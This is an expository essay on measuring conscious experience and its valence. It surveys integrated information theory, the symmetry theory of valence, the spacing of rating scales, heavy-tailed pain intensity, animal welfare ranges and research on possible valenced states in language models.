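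Dennett describes two coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn, who have both stopped enjoying the coffee they used to love. Chase thinks the coffee tastes the same as ever but that he no longer likes that taste. Sanborn thinks his taste buds have changed, so that he no longer gets the taste he liked. Dennett argues that neither man can tell whether he is right by looking inward, and doubts that there is a private fact for them to be right or wrong about. This challenges Moen's view that a taste can stay much the same while its pleasantness changes.

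Illusionism is appealing because scientists would only have to explain why people believe in qualia and talk about them, which is an ordinary question about brains. The usual objection is that an illusion of pain is already painful. A mirage can look like water without being water, but if something seems to hurt, it hurts. Illusionists answer that "seems" only means that the brain represents the state as hurting. Many people find this impossible to believe about their own toothache, which shows how strong the belief in qualia is but not that it is true.

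An illusionist can still hold the aim by restating it as wanting fewer states that grip a being's attention, disrupt its plans and make it desperate to escape, and more states that it welcomes and wants to prolong. This changes nothing in practice for the woman with the burning arm, but minds unlike ours are harder to judge. A crab may have some of these reactions and lack others, and on this view no hidden fact about its feelings settles whether that is enough. The illusionist therefore has to decide which reactions matter and how much.

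Her restated aim also moves towards the preference view, because it largely replaces feeling with wanting and avoiding. She would need a reason not to count the digital mind that wants there to be fourteen stars, and could borrow the reply that its wish is too trivial.

### Which computation a system runs

People who accept that experience is real often think it depends on computation, so that a computer running the same program as a brain would have the same experiences. But there may be no fact about which computation a physical system runs. Suppose an electronic gate's output voltage is high only when both of its input voltages are high. If high voltage stands for 1 and low for 0, the gate computes "and", because it gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high voltage stands for 0 and low for 1, the same gate computes "or", because it gives 1 when at least one input is 1. The wiring doesn't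 determine which reading is correct. John Searle went much further, arguing that, on a generous enough reading, the wall behind him was running a word processor.

The usual reply is that a real computer must also be able to respond correctly to inputs it never receives. Searle's wall wouldn't respond to a keystroke, so it isn't running the program. The gate is a harder case, since it responds correctly under both readings. A defender can say that experience depends on the pattern of causes that the two readings share. But this leaves open the scale at which to look for the pattern, because one chip can be described as a few large units or billions of small ones.

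Whether digital computers can be conscious matters a great deal to anyone counting future minds. Gómez-Emilsson reports in *On Dark Rooms, Jhanas, Ecstasy, and the Symmetry Theory of Valence* (2021) that he and his colleagues think they can't be, while Shulman and Bostrom assume they can.

### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, ties experience to causes and effects inside a physical system instead of to a program. Tononi starts with properties that every experience seems to have, such as being one whole, having definite limits, and having related parts. He then asks what a physical system must be like to match these properties.

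Because experience is whole, the system's present state must carry information about its own past and future that its parts don't carry separately. When candidate systems overlap, as a brain does with each of its halves, only the one with the most of this integrated information has an experience. In principle, this gives a definite answer about which systems have experiences and where one mind ends. The pattern of causes and effects within the system determines what the experience is like. The quantity of experience is Φ (phi), the sum of the integrated information across that pattern.

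Grasso, Hendren and Tononi (2026), in *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure*, compare this project to chemistry, which explains countless compounds with a few elements and ways of bonding. They break the feeling of visual space down into spots. Each spot contains smaller spots and lies inside larger ones, and overlapping neighbours join to form bigger spots. In a flat grid of units with two-way links, groups of units overlap in the same way, and parts of the visual cortex look roughly like such a grid. The feeling of time passing has a direction, since each moment points towards what has just gone by, and they match it to a chain of units with one-way links.

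They have no comparable analysis of red or pain, because people can't find parts in those qualities by introspection. They suggest that a bee sting may combine a burning quality, a place on the body, a duration, a negative valence and an urge to pull away, but they call their account of such experiences "a proof of concept and an open research program". We might therefore be able to use the theory to identify which systems have experiences long before we could use it to rank those experiences. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, find it hard to see how the theory could account for the capacity for suffering.

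They also show that Φ has no definite value for a brain. The formula needs the probability of a system's next state given only its present state, but in the usual models of the brain, the next state also depends on earlier ones. Researchers have calculated the theory's quantities only for toy systems with a few on-off units. For brains they use stand-ins, a practice Barrett and colleagues compare to judging a country's standard of living by its GDP.

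The most successful stand-in for Φ measures how varied the brain's electrical response is after a magnetic pulse. The response is reliably less varied in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in waking rest, and doctors use the measure to assess unresponsive patients with brain injuries. Other theories of consciousness can also explain this difference. When researchers tried several stand-ins for Φ on simple models, the same change often raised some measures and lowered others.

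Even if someone could calculate Φ, it would be a poor thing to maximise. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that a large enough grid of inactive logic gates would have a higher Φ than any human brain. Barrett and colleagues answer that the grid would have only a bare experience of empty space, which would begin when someone assembled the grid and never change after that. Their answer makes Aaronson's example less absurd, but it also implies that a higher Φ needn't come with a richer experience, let alone a better one.

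### The dispute over whether the theory is science

In September 2023, more than 100 academics accused integrated information theory of being pseudoscience in an open letter, according to Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) in *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*. They were responding to an experiment by the Cogitate Consortium, a group of laboratories that tested the theory against a leading rival, which holds that a thought or sight becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. The New York Times (2025) reported that the critics complained the experiment did not test the fundamental parts of integrated information theory. They also objected that the theory might imply that even plants are slightly conscious.

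The consortium published its results as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025). Supporters of both theories had agreed on the predictions in advance, and a neutral team ran the tests. The recordings did not show the lasting synchrony at the back of the brain that integrated information theory predicts. That theory's supporters suspect that the electrodes covered too little of the brain to detect it. The results also went against some of global neuronal workspace theory's predictions.

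In March 2025, critics signing as a group (IIT-Concerned, Klincewicz and Cheng) argued in *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?* that the core claims of integrated information theory are untestable even in principle. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues replied in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?* that the theory accounts for consciousness in testable terms, and that the attack exposes a crisis in the dominant view of the mind as computation.

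Each side is right about a different part of the theory. Tononi and his colleagues can test some predictions on people who can describe what they see, and the consortium did so. But nobody can ask an idle grid or a plant whether it feels anything, and as long as Φ has no definite value for a brain, no brain experiment can test the exact formula. This matters for the long-term goal because the beings whose experience is most in doubt can't report it.

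### Mapping qualia by similarity

Saying what red is like is harder than saying that it looks more like orange than like blue. Researchers in the Qualia Structure programme use such comparisons to build maps of experience. In one study that Hendren and colleagues describe, people judged how similar 93 colours were to one another. The researchers then aligned two people's maps using only the distances within each map, without assuming that one person's red matches the other's. The maps lined up well among people with typical colour vision, and the method can show how colour-blind people's maps differ.

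This is a cheap and repeatable way to study the structure that Johnson assumes. It also works for experiences we know less about, such as tastes and smells. But Hendren and colleagues point out that two people with matching maps might still have different experiences. They also raise the mathematician Max Newman's objection that if a quale is only a set of relations, almost any collection with enough members can fit its description. For example, with suitably chosen relations, three coins in a row stand in the same relations as three shades of grey. Tononi's group would answer that each quale also has its own internal structure, though the group has not yet found one for colours.

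A similarity map doesn't show which feelings are good and which are bad. If a row of feelings runs from agony through indifference to bliss, reversing the row leaves every distance between them the same. Researchers would therefore have to ask people which experiences are better as well as which are alike.

The maps might be more useful to someone who values variety. Some mathematical measures estimate how many effectively distinct points a map contains, and researchers have tried them on similarity judgements of colours and emotion words. Such a measure could help decide whether each wine counts as its own kind of experience.

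### From music to symmetry

The symmetry theory of valence is the most explicit formula anyone has offered for how good an experience feels. The hypothesis is that the symmetry of the mathematical object describing an experience determines how pleasant the experience is. Johnson proposed it in *Principia Qualia* without having such an object for any real system. The argument assumes that experiences match mathematical objects, so any clear difference between experiences should have a counterpart in the objects.

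Johnson suggests that valence is global, simple, indivisible and important. It is global in that it belongs to a whole experience, whereas a patch of green occupies only part of one. Johnson then looks for a mathematical property that fits the same description, using hints from neuroscience, physics and pleasures that have no obvious evolutionary explanation.

Music is the main example of such a pleasure. Johnson argues that it stays powerful even without lyrics or social bonding, and that dissonance can quickly spoil it. Infants of two and four months seem to prefer consonant sounds, and playing two favourite songs at once is worse than playing one. Johnson infers from hints like these that pleasure involves some kind of regularity or harmony, though he admits that this is not a formal deduction. He proposes symmetry as the best candidate.

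The last step is the weakest, because smoothness and connectedness are also simple properties of a whole object, and Johnson has no decisive reason for preferring symmetry to them. Music may also be a misleading example, since consonance might cause pleasure, as chocolate does, without being what pleasure consists of.

The Qualia Research Institute's reference page *Symmetry Theory of Valence* states the hypothesis more formally. Let D be the set of all possible recordings of a brain and S the set of all possible moments of experience, each a mathematical object. A function C maps a recording to the corresponding object in S, and an interpreter I derives the properties of the experience from that object. The hypothesis is that the valence derived this way corresponds to the object's symmetry, though C, I and S are all still unknown.

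According to the page, the theory would be ill-defined if the choice of S were arbitrary, since infinitely many other sets of objects could yield the same readings. Kleiner and Ludwig found this problem. It affects symmetry directly, because a plain square has eight symmetries but only one if its description also records a different colour for each corner. The page includes Johnson's suggestion that the physical description of whatever gives rise to experience may eventually serve as the object. Until then, researchers could favour the object that takes the least work to construct from the data.

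### Predictions and tests

Johnson proposes several tests that don't require the exact object. A symmetrical pattern repeats itself, so a computer can store it in less space. More pleasant brain states should therefore compress better, if the people are equally conscious. The condition is needed because the brain's responses also become more uniform under anaesthesia. But Φ is unavailable, so researchers would have to check it with the same rough stand-ins as before. Gómez-Emilsson also holds that compressibility only correlates with valence, so this test could fail even if valence depends on symmetry.

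Another prediction is that harmonic stimulation of the brain should feel better than dissonant stimulation. Johnson suggests applying weak magnetic pulses to the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, at frequencies such as 1, 2, 4 and 6 hertz, and comparing them with pulses at 1.01, 2.01, 3.98 and 6.02 hertz. It would be striking if people enjoyed the first pattern much more, because the two are so similar. Johnson says the test may need custom equipment and would cost more than the available budget. A cheaper version would stimulate the vagus nerve through the ear, either in or out of time with music.

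Gómez-Emilsson describes a sharper test. The brain has small "pleasure centres", which on the symmetry theory work by helping to bring distant parts of the brain into harmony. If so, creating large-scale harmony should feel good even with the pleasure centres suppressed, and stimulating the centres should not feel good with the harmony blocked. Theories on which the pleasure centres matter in themselves imply the opposite.

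The institute has also proposed a consonance measure for brain scans. The neuroscientist Selen Atasoy found a way to break brain activity down into the natural vibrations of the brain's wiring, much like separating a chord into notes. The measure scores each pair of vibrations for consonance and dissonance, gives stronger vibrations more weight, and adds up the results. Gómez-Emilsson expects very pleasant states to score high on consonance. But this prediction is a poor test of the theory, because by his account a positive result would validate the theory while a negative one wouldn't refute it, since symmetry could show up in other ways.

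So far, the proponents have mostly cited existing findings that fit, such as the appeal of symmetrical buildings and of octaves, and a 2019 study in which meditators in a blissful state showed a brain rhythm at 5.6 hertz with a harmonic at about 11.2. Seizures are an obvious counterexample, since they make large parts of the brain fire together and are often unpleasant. Gómez-Emilsson replies that most seizures lack the harmonics that appeared in the meditators. The distinction is reasonable, but he drew it after seeing the data.

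Critics with a background in neuroscience complained that the proponents are very confident on very little evidence. They asked for a simple study that would put people in a scanner, make them feel peaceful or distressed, and check whether the consonance score changes. They also asked why brain areas firing out of step should hurt, when the brain seems to use such differences to keep similar memories apart.

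The proponents answered in 2021 that by dissonance they mean something more like two neighbouring piano keys sounding together than firing out of step. They found their early results promising but had no peer-reviewed test, which they attributed to noisy scans, ordinary electrical recordings that can't locate activity precisely enough, and a shortage of money. These are fair reasons for not having finished a study, but they don't justify confidence in its outcome.

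### Counting symmetries

Simple shapes show what the formula still lacks. A symmetry of a shape is a way of turning it or flipping it over that leaves it looking the same. Leaving the shape alone counts as a symmetry. A scalene triangle, whose sides all differ in length, has only that one. A square has 8 (four rotations and four flips), and a regular hexagon has 12.

Someone who wants a score for symmetry could use this number directly. They could also take its logarithm, as scientists often do with quantities that grow quickly, or divide it by the number of ways to rearrange the shape's corners, so that shapes don't score higher just for having more corners.

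| Shape | Number of symmetries | Logarithm (base 2) | Symmetries as a share of corner arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalene triangle | 1 | 0 | 1 in 6 |
| Square | 8 | 3 | 1 in 3 |
| Regular hexagon | 12 | 3.6 | 1 in 60 |

The first two scores give the same order but different gaps. By the raw count, the step from triangle to square is less than twice the step from square to hexagon, while by the logarithm it is about five times as large. The third score puts the hexagon last. So even if everyone agreed on the object that describes an experience, "more symmetry feels better" would not determine how to rank experiences, much less what units to measure them in.

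None of the scores in the table can be negative, so it also isn't clear how they would represent pain. Gómez-Emilsson treats random noise as neutral and expects some of the worst experiences to be almost perfectly regular, with a few jarring breaks. A square with a small nick cut off-centre in one side illustrates such a state. Like the scalene triangle, it has no symmetry except the trivial one of leaving it unmoved, so counting symmetries would give agony and indifference the same score. A workable formula would have to measure how a pattern falls short of symmetry, which is the aim of the consonance measure.

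The raw count also increases with the number of sides. A regular shape with a hundred sides has 200 symmetries, and a circle has infinitely many. A blank, endless plane has all of the circle's symmetries and can also slide in any direction without looking different. If the count measured pleasure, the best possible experience would be completely featureless.

### Whether a featureless state could be the best

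Gómez-Emilsson says the regularity that matters is in a person's inner state, not in what the person sees or hears. This is his reply to what many people would take as a refutation, that an empty room is boring and a monotonous tone is worse. The brain expects variety, so a dark room constantly surprises it, and the surprises create dissonance. He also thinks boredom is a mechanism that disturbs symmetrical states, which would have helped our ancestors move on and learn something new. A symphony is more enjoyable than a metronome because it is regular enough to be beautiful and unpredictable enough to prevent boredom.

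He accepts the rest of the conclusion. He expects the most pleasant states to contain almost no information, and says that with enough concentration even a metronome can be blissful. Some experienced meditators describe deep bliss in states with hardly any content. If their reports are accurate, a featureless state needn't be dull, and the objection is much weaker. Someone who values richness or variety for its own sake could agree that these states feel wonderful and still not want a future made of them.

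The reply also makes the theory harder to test. If a regular sound pleases someone, that supports the theory, but if it bores her, proponents can say that boredom has disturbed the symmetry of her inner state. To prevent this, researchers would need to measure the dissonance in her brain before asking her how she feels.

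## Measuring experience and comparing it across minds

Even if every experience has a definite valence, nobody has built an instrument that can measure it, so researchers mostly ask people how they feel. They can't test these reports the way a thermometer maker tests a new model in boiling water, because no experience has a valence that everyone already agrees on. They can only check one kind of report against another, or against what people do.

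### Asking people how they feel

In momentary sampling, a phone beeps several times a day and the person rates how she felt just before the beep. She hardly has to remember anything, but the interruptions are tiresome, and the ratings will usually miss rare events such as a cluster headache. With an end-of-day diary, she gives one rating each evening. In day reconstruction, she divides the previous day into episodes and says where she was, whom she was with and how she felt in each.

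In *Comparability of Emotion Dynamics Derived From Ecological Momentary Assessments*, Schneider, Junghaenel and colleagues (2020) had 90 people aged 50 or over report their moods in three ways. For a week, participants reported their mood when beeped six times a day and kept a diary each evening. They also reconstructed one of those days. The methods gave largely similar results for who was happier on average. Beep and diary reports correlated at 0.95 or more (1 would be perfect agreement), and day reconstruction correlated with both at 0.74 or more. Results for how long a person's moods lasted were much less similar, with some correlations below 0.2.

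Two methods can correlate highly because they put people in nearly the same order, yet still give different numbers. In *Real-time Symptom Assessment in Patients With Endometriosis*, the pain that 19 patients recalled at the end of the day averaged 4.31, while their momentary ratings averaged 3.29 and each day's highest rating averaged 4.80. The patients seem to have remembered a day's pain as closer to its worst moment than to its average. A treatment that only slightly eased the worst half hour might therefore look better in an end-of-day diary than it felt over the whole day.

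Many surveys ask people how satisfied they are with their lives rather than how they feel. A woman with burning pain in her arm might answer 8 out of 10 because she is proud of her children. Life satisfaction is therefore only indirect evidence of how someone's life feels, although much of the research on rating scales is about it.

### Whether every point is the same size

If scores from 0 to 10 are only ordinal, we can't add or average them. In *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales*, Plant (2024) defends treating them as cardinal. This requires that each point represents the same amount of feeling, and that one person's 7 means the same as another's. Plant thinks these conditions hold closely enough that treating the scores as cardinal rarely leads to wrong conclusions.

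Plant's main argument is that people answering a survey usually want the researcher to understand them but can't ask how others are using the scale, so they look for the most obvious way to use it. The economist Thomas Schelling gave his students a similar problem when he asked how they would meet a stranger in New York without having agreed on a time or place. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Station. Plant thinks the equally obvious way to use a scale is to make the steps equal and let the ends stand for the realistic limits of the feeling. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng had suggested a scale whose steps represent larger differences in feeling near the ends. Plant replies that nobody could guess how much larger a particular respondent meant those differences to be.

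This shows what a sensible respondent would try to do, but not whether she can do it. Spacing marks evenly along a ruler is easy, but it is much harder to judge whether going from misery to sadness is as big a change as going from contentment to joy.

Plant also cites evidence that people do fairly well at keeping the points on a rating scale evenly spaced. In a study by Andrew Oswald, people's ratings of their own height rose in nearly a straight line with their measured height. Alan Krueger and David Schkade asked people about their mood twice, a week apart, and found that scores changed by similar amounts whether people were happy or unhappy. If the top points covered a much wider range of feeling than the others, the same real change in mood should produce smaller changes in score near the top. However, this reasoning assumes that happy people's moods really vary as much as unhappy people's.

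In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) tested more directly how 1,268 British adults use such scales. They told half of the participants to treat the steps between points as equal and compared their answers with the other half's. They also compared ratings of height and weight with the real figures, and let people draw their own scales with sliders. They summarised the results with a number, C, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between points divided by its largest possible value. C is 0 if all the gaps are equal and 1 if one gap takes up the whole scale.

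The estimates of C ranged from 0.105 to 0.151, so the scales were only slightly uneven. The methods gave different results for which points were further apart, but Kaiser and Lepinteur consider a C above 0.3 unlikely.

Even slightly uneven spacing between the points on a scale can matter. Suppose a job scheme moves ten people from 3 to 5 and another ten from 9 to 8. The average rises if the steps are equal, but it falls if the step from 8 to 9 is worth more than the two steps from 3 to 5. If the scheme had moved nobody down, no stretching of the scale could reverse the result. Kaiser and Lepinteur reran the analyses in 73 papers on well-being and found that about 20% of the results could change direction under a plausible spacing of the points, or about 60% if they allowed any spacing that kept the points in order.

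The relative size of effects was much less reliable. Estimates of how much income would make up for being unemployed could vary tenfold across plausible spacings between points on the scale. Plant is therefore mostly right about whether something helps or harms, but too optimistic about practical conclusions in general. A charity choosing between two programmes that both help needs to know which helps more, and the scales are least reliable for that comparison.

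Pain scales may be less evenly spaced than scales of life satisfaction. In *Is the Pain Visual Analogue Scale Linear and Responsive to Change?*, Kersten, White and Tennant (2014) studied 221 patients waiting for a new hip or knee, who marked their pain on a line each day. They used Rasch analysis, which estimates the real distances between answers from the pattern of people's responses. *Psychometric Properties of the Pain Numeric Rating Scale* reports that this study and a similar one both concluded that equal distances on the line did not represent equal differences in pain, and that the scale's sensitivity to change depended on how much pain the patient was in.

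### How far experience stretches

Equal steps on a pain scale aren't enough to show that one pain is twice as bad as another. A day at 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as a day at 10, because zero on that scale doesn't mean the absence of heat. *What Is the Numerical Nature of Pain Relief?* calls a scale with a true zero a ratio scale. If a pain scale runs from 0 to 10 in equal steps and 0 means no pain, a pain of 10 is ten times as intense as a pain of 1, and no pain can be worse than a 10.

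Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, think this range is far too narrow. They propose that the most intense pleasures and pains people can feel are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest, and common enough to matter for policy. The intensity of feelings would then be heavy-tailed, like wealth, with extreme cases much more common than in a bell curve.

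They tested this with a 2019 online survey on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small tasks, and paid each respondent $1.75. They discarded 13 of the 110 responses because these seemed to come from bots or from people who weren't taking the survey seriously, leaving 97. The respondents, aged 21 to 64, named the most intense pleasures and pains they could remember and scored each on a slider from 0 to 10 that allowed one decimal place. They also wrote how many times more intense the strongest was than the second strongest.

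The median answer was 2 for both pleasure and pain. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy infer that only about six doublings would separate the mildest experience from one a hundred times as intense. This is slightly low, since reaching 100 takes about 6.6 doublings. At least three quarters of the respondents with clear answers gave a ratio of 1.5 or more. At a ratio of 1.5, reaching 100 takes about 11.4 steps, not the ten stated in the paper.

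A bigger problem is the assumption that the steps stay the same size further down. In heavy-tailed distributions, the gap between the largest and second-largest values tends to be unusually wide. For example, in the Pareto distribution, which economists often use to model large fortunes, if the median ratio between the top two values is 2, the median ratio between the second and third is only about 1.4. More steps would then be needed to reach 100, and the survey doesn't show whether people's experiences contain that many.

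The survey also compared people's descriptions with their scores. Someone who scores two pains at 10 and 8 implies that the worse one was 1.25 times as intense, yet she may describe it as twice as intense. The described ratio was larger than the implied one for 88% of respondents on pleasure and 86% on pain. These percentages come from 64 and 65 people respectively, after Gómez-Emilsson and Percy left out unclear or contradictory answers.

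This could mean that the top of the scale squeezes large differences in pain into a small range of scores. Someone who rated her second-worst pain 8 out of 10 couldn't show a ratio above 1.25, however much worse her worst pain felt. But people also say "twice as bad" loosely, to mean "a lot worse". The result shows that people's scores and descriptions conflict, but not which is closer to what they felt.

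For another test, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy simulated a thousand people who each remember 10, 100 or 1,000 experiences. They drew the intensities from either a bell curve or a lognormal distribution, which has a heavier tail, and calculated the ratio between each person's two strongest experiences. The lognormal version matched the 77 clear answers about pleasure better in every case. However, they first rescaled each set of ratios to run from 0 to 1, so the test compared only the shapes of the curves. One respondent answered 99, while three quarters answered 3.5 or less, and that one answer stretched the curve. A few people who exaggerate could produce the same shape.

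Gómez-Emilsson and Percy acknowledge that their respondents may have exaggerated, misremembered or struggled with ratios. They call for a larger survey, but none seems to have appeared. Percy is at the University of Derby, and Gómez-Emilsson works at the Qualia Research Institute, which approved the survey's funding and ethics. The institute had already argued for long-tailed experience in *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain*, so the survey was not an independent test.

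The Labeled Magnitude Scale, which some pain researchers use instead of a scale from 0 to 10, gives some support to the proposed factor of 100. It places verbal labels at uneven distances, and *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals* says it appears to be a ratio scale. In one version, a barely detectable pain is at 0.014, a strong pain at 0.354 and the most intense sensation imaginable at 1, so the most intense sensation is about 70 times as strong as the barely detectable pain. But this scale measures how strong a sensation is, which may differ from how bad it feels, and few people reach the most intense sensation they can imagine.

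The Qualia Research Institute's earlier argument relies on Weber's law, that people notice a change in a light or sound only if it is large enough relative to the original level. On the usual explanation, experience itself grows more slowly than the stimulus. The institute suggests that for valence, experience keeps growing but people become worse at noticing differences. Plant objects that researchers who derive such laws from ratings have already assumed that ratings track experience linearly, so they can't use the laws to show that ratings compress it.

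Weber's law also complicates a thought experiment in the 2023 paper. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy imagine increasing a person's pain very slowly and counting each change she notices, to show that a wider range of feeling would be a real difference and not a different choice of units. But if people notice a change in a feeling only when it is a large enough proportion of the feeling's current intensity, the steps get larger as the pain increases. If each step were 10% of the current level, a hundredfold increase would take only about 48 steps. The count could confirm that one person has a wider range than another, but it wouldn't measure how wide either range is.

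The worst pains are plausibly far more than ten times as intense as a mild ache. The factor of 100 is still a guess, and so is how often people reach such extremes.

### One severe pain against twenty moderate ones

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest a compromise with Plant, in which people use equal steps up to about 8 and squeeze everything more intense into the points above. To see what difference this makes, suppose a clinic can lower either one patient's pain from 9 to 8 or twenty patients' pain from 5 to 4, for the same length of time. In the table, a move from 5 to 4 is one unit of relief, and all the patients are assumed to use the scale the same way.

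| How the clinic reads the scale | One patient, 9 to 8 | Twenty patients, 5 to 4 | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps are equal | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| The top two steps together equal the bottom eight | 4 | 20 | 0.25 |
| 10 is ten times as intense as 8, with the last two steps equal | 36 | 20 | 0.58 |
| 10 is ten times as intense as 9, with all lower steps equal | 1 | 20 | 0.89 |

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy recommend that analysts check their results against the spacing in the second row. That spacing makes severe pain count for four times as much, but the clinic should still treat the twenty. With the spacing in the third row, it should treat the one. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy think the gap between 8 and 10 may be this large, but the third row's C is nearly twice the upper limit of what Kaiser and Lepinteur consider likely. That limit comes from questions about life satisfaction, height and weight,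 so it isn't decisive for extreme pain.

The last row is the least even, but the clinic should again treat the twenty, because all the extra intensity lies above 9. The clinic therefore has to know where a scale's compression begins, not just that the scale is compressed at the top.

Some people with cluster headaches rate their pain on the KIP scale. According to its instructions, a 10 is ten times as intense as a 5. If each point multiplies the intensity by the same amount, going from 9 to 8 reduces it about 6.3 times as much as going from 5 to 4. That would justify lowering one person's pain from 9 to 8 before lowering six people's from 5 to 4, but not before lowering twenty people's.

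### One person's seven and another's

A scale that works for one person can still be unreliable for comparing people. Suppose Anna rates her pain after a knee operation at 7 and Ben rates his at 4. Anna may be in more pain, or she may use higher numbers for the same pain. People also rate the same stimulus very differently, which could likewise reflect differences in their pain or in how they use the scale.

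Plant points out that random differences in how people use the scale tend to cancel out in large groups. This helps a health service compare two hospitals, but not a nurse who has to choose between Anna and Ben. It also doesn't help if one whole group uses the scale differently from another, as might happen if Finns were more reluctant than Americans to complain.

One way to detect such differences is to have people rate the same imaginary person, such as John, a 63-year-old widower with heart trouble, little spare money and ten grandchildren who visit him regularly. If everyone pictures John's life the same way, different ratings of it must come from different uses of the scale. Plant reports that adjusting for this in a European study moved Denmark from first to third in life satisfaction, but shifted the average country by only about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. In a worldwide study,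 the adjustment turned women's small lead over men (2.95 to 2.93) into a small deficit (2.91 to 2.93).

However, about 30% of Germans thought John was satisfied or very satisfied, while 20% thought he was dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. They may have disagreed about how good his life was, rather than about what the numbers mean. Plant suggests checking whether people attach the same numbers to words like "bad" and "fantastic", and a YouGov survey found that they roughly do. But this doesn't show that people use the words for the same experiences, since Anna and Ben could agree that "terrible" means 9 out of 10 and still use it for different amounts of pain.

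Plant's best reason for optimism is that people should have similar ideas of the best and worst that anyone can feel, because they share the same biology and see one another fall in love, win, grieve and go hungry. In a pilot survey of 128 people, the Happier Lives Institute found tentative evidence that people treat the steps between numbers on the scale as roughly equal, but it couldn't settle whether they mean the same thing by each number. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy note that some of the participants took 10 to mean the most extreme state possible for any human, and others the most extreme possible for themselves. Someone who has never felt much joy could truthfully rate her best day a 4 on the first reading and a 10 on the second.

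The wording of a question also affects the results. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) reports that two standard questions, how satisfied people are with their lives and where they would place their lives on a ladder, put countries in different orders. A difference of a few places in a ranking is therefore weak evidence of whose life feels better.

Brain scans might eventually help compare pain between people, but researchers would first have to determine which brain activity indicates more pain. They currently do this by asking people to rate their pain. If a scan predicts that Anna will rate her pain a 7 and Ben will rate his a 4, the difference may reflect how much pain they feel or how they use the rating scale.

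### Hens, shrimp and other animals

Animals can't rate their experiences on a scale from 0 to 10. An animal's behaviour may show that it prefers one state to another, but it is much harder to tell whether a hen's worst pain is as intense as a human's. *Differences in the Intensity of Valenced Experience across Species* finds no good way to measure this across species, though fast brain rhythms in the gamma band may track the intensity of pain in both humans and other mammals. It also notes that greater intelligence could make experiences more or less intense. For example, a dog at the vet could suffer more than a human would because it doesn't know the pain will soon be over, or less because it can't dread the appointment in advance.

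The philosopher Bob Fischer led the best-known attempt to put numbers on these differences, at the research organisation Rethink Priorities. His team estimated each species' welfare range, the distance between the worst and best states a member can be in. They assumed hedonism and that the best states are as good as the worst are bad. They searched the research on eleven farmed species for more than 90 traits that might bear on how much an animal can feel, such as showing signs of anxiety or giving something up to avoid pain. They used several models to turn the traits into a welfare range, with humans at 1, and lowered the results to allow for the chance that a species feels nothing.

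Their middle estimates, published in 2023, were about 0.5 for pigs, 0.33 for chickens and 0.03 for shrimp. These were very uncertain, and for chickens the 5th and 95th percentiles were 0.002 and 0.87. On the middle estimate, sparing three hens their worst possible pain would do as much good as sparing one person the worst possible human pain. It would take about 500 hens at the low end of the range and just over one at the high end.

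The figures depend on the list of traits, and nobody can check that list against how intensely an animal feels. A trait such as learning from experience may show that an animal is clever without showing how much it can suffer. The assumption about best and worst states is also doubtful if evolution made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, as Shulman and Bostrom suggest. Still, anyone who spends money on both people and hens compares them implicitly, and the estimates at least open that comparison to criticism. Finding out how a particular hen feels on a particular day still requires observing the hen.

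### What a machine's states would feel like

Unlike hens, many digital minds can answer a questionnaire fluently, but their fluency may only reflect the human writing they learned from. It is also unclear whether they experience anything.

McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, proposes setting aside whether a system is conscious and asking whether it has states that would feel good or bad if it were. He compares this to asking whether sharks experience colour. Sharks lack the cells needed to tell colours apart, so we can conclude that they don't see in colour even if we don't know whether they are conscious. Similarly, a machine with no states that would feel good or bad can't suffer, whether or not it is conscious.

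McClelland's proposal requires only that a state would feel bad if it were conscious, not that it already has valence. In response to the possible objection that an unfelt pain is a contradiction, he says that some psychologists have found evidence of unconscious emotions, and that his proposal works even if they are wrong.

He recommends that developers avoid building systems with such states. This would prevent digital suffering without requiring anyone to solve the problem of consciousness, though developers might have to forgo some advanced systems if those turn out to need such states. The test is less useful to someone who hopes to create digital happiness. She could learn that a machine's states would be blissful if it were conscious and still not know whether she had created any bliss. For an illusionist, the test might settle most of what matters, because she cares about how a state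 affects a system and not about an extra inner quality.

Researchers have begun looking for such states in language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a review of this work, describes a study in which Ren and colleagues compared 42 models' reports of their own state with their later rankings of the interactions. The average correlation was 0.47, so one measure accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the other. The two measures matched better in more capable models, which could mean that these models' states are more orderly or that they are better at giving consistent answers.

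In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) compared the preferences that models stated with how the models behaved in a virtual environment and which topics they chose to talk about. Stated preferences and behaviour often matched, more closely in some models than in others. But the models' answers to a questionnaire about purpose and autonomy changed when the researchers reworded the prompts without changing their meaning. Tagliabue and Dung say they don't know whether their methods measure welfare.

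McClelland adds that a model might be playing a character whose preferences are not its own, and that in animals, feelings such as joy and anger are partly bodily. It is hard to say what the equivalent would be in a system without a body. He thinks ordinary research can make progress on these problems, though not on consciousness. That may be too hopeful, because researchers have no accepted theory of what makes a state pleasant even in humans. His test may also not measure how intense a feeling would be, in which case researchers couldn't use it to compare a machine's distress with a person's.

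### What experts expect

In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad asked 67 experts for forecasts about digital minds (*Futures with Digital Minds*, 2025). A system counted as a digital mind only if it could have experiences and had at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that such minds are possible and a 50% chance that they will exist by 2050.

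The experts then supposed that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system built by 2040. Their median estimate was that the combined capacity of digital minds to benefit or suffer would equal that of a billion humans within five years of the first one, and a trillion within ten. A few expected this to take centuries or never to happen.

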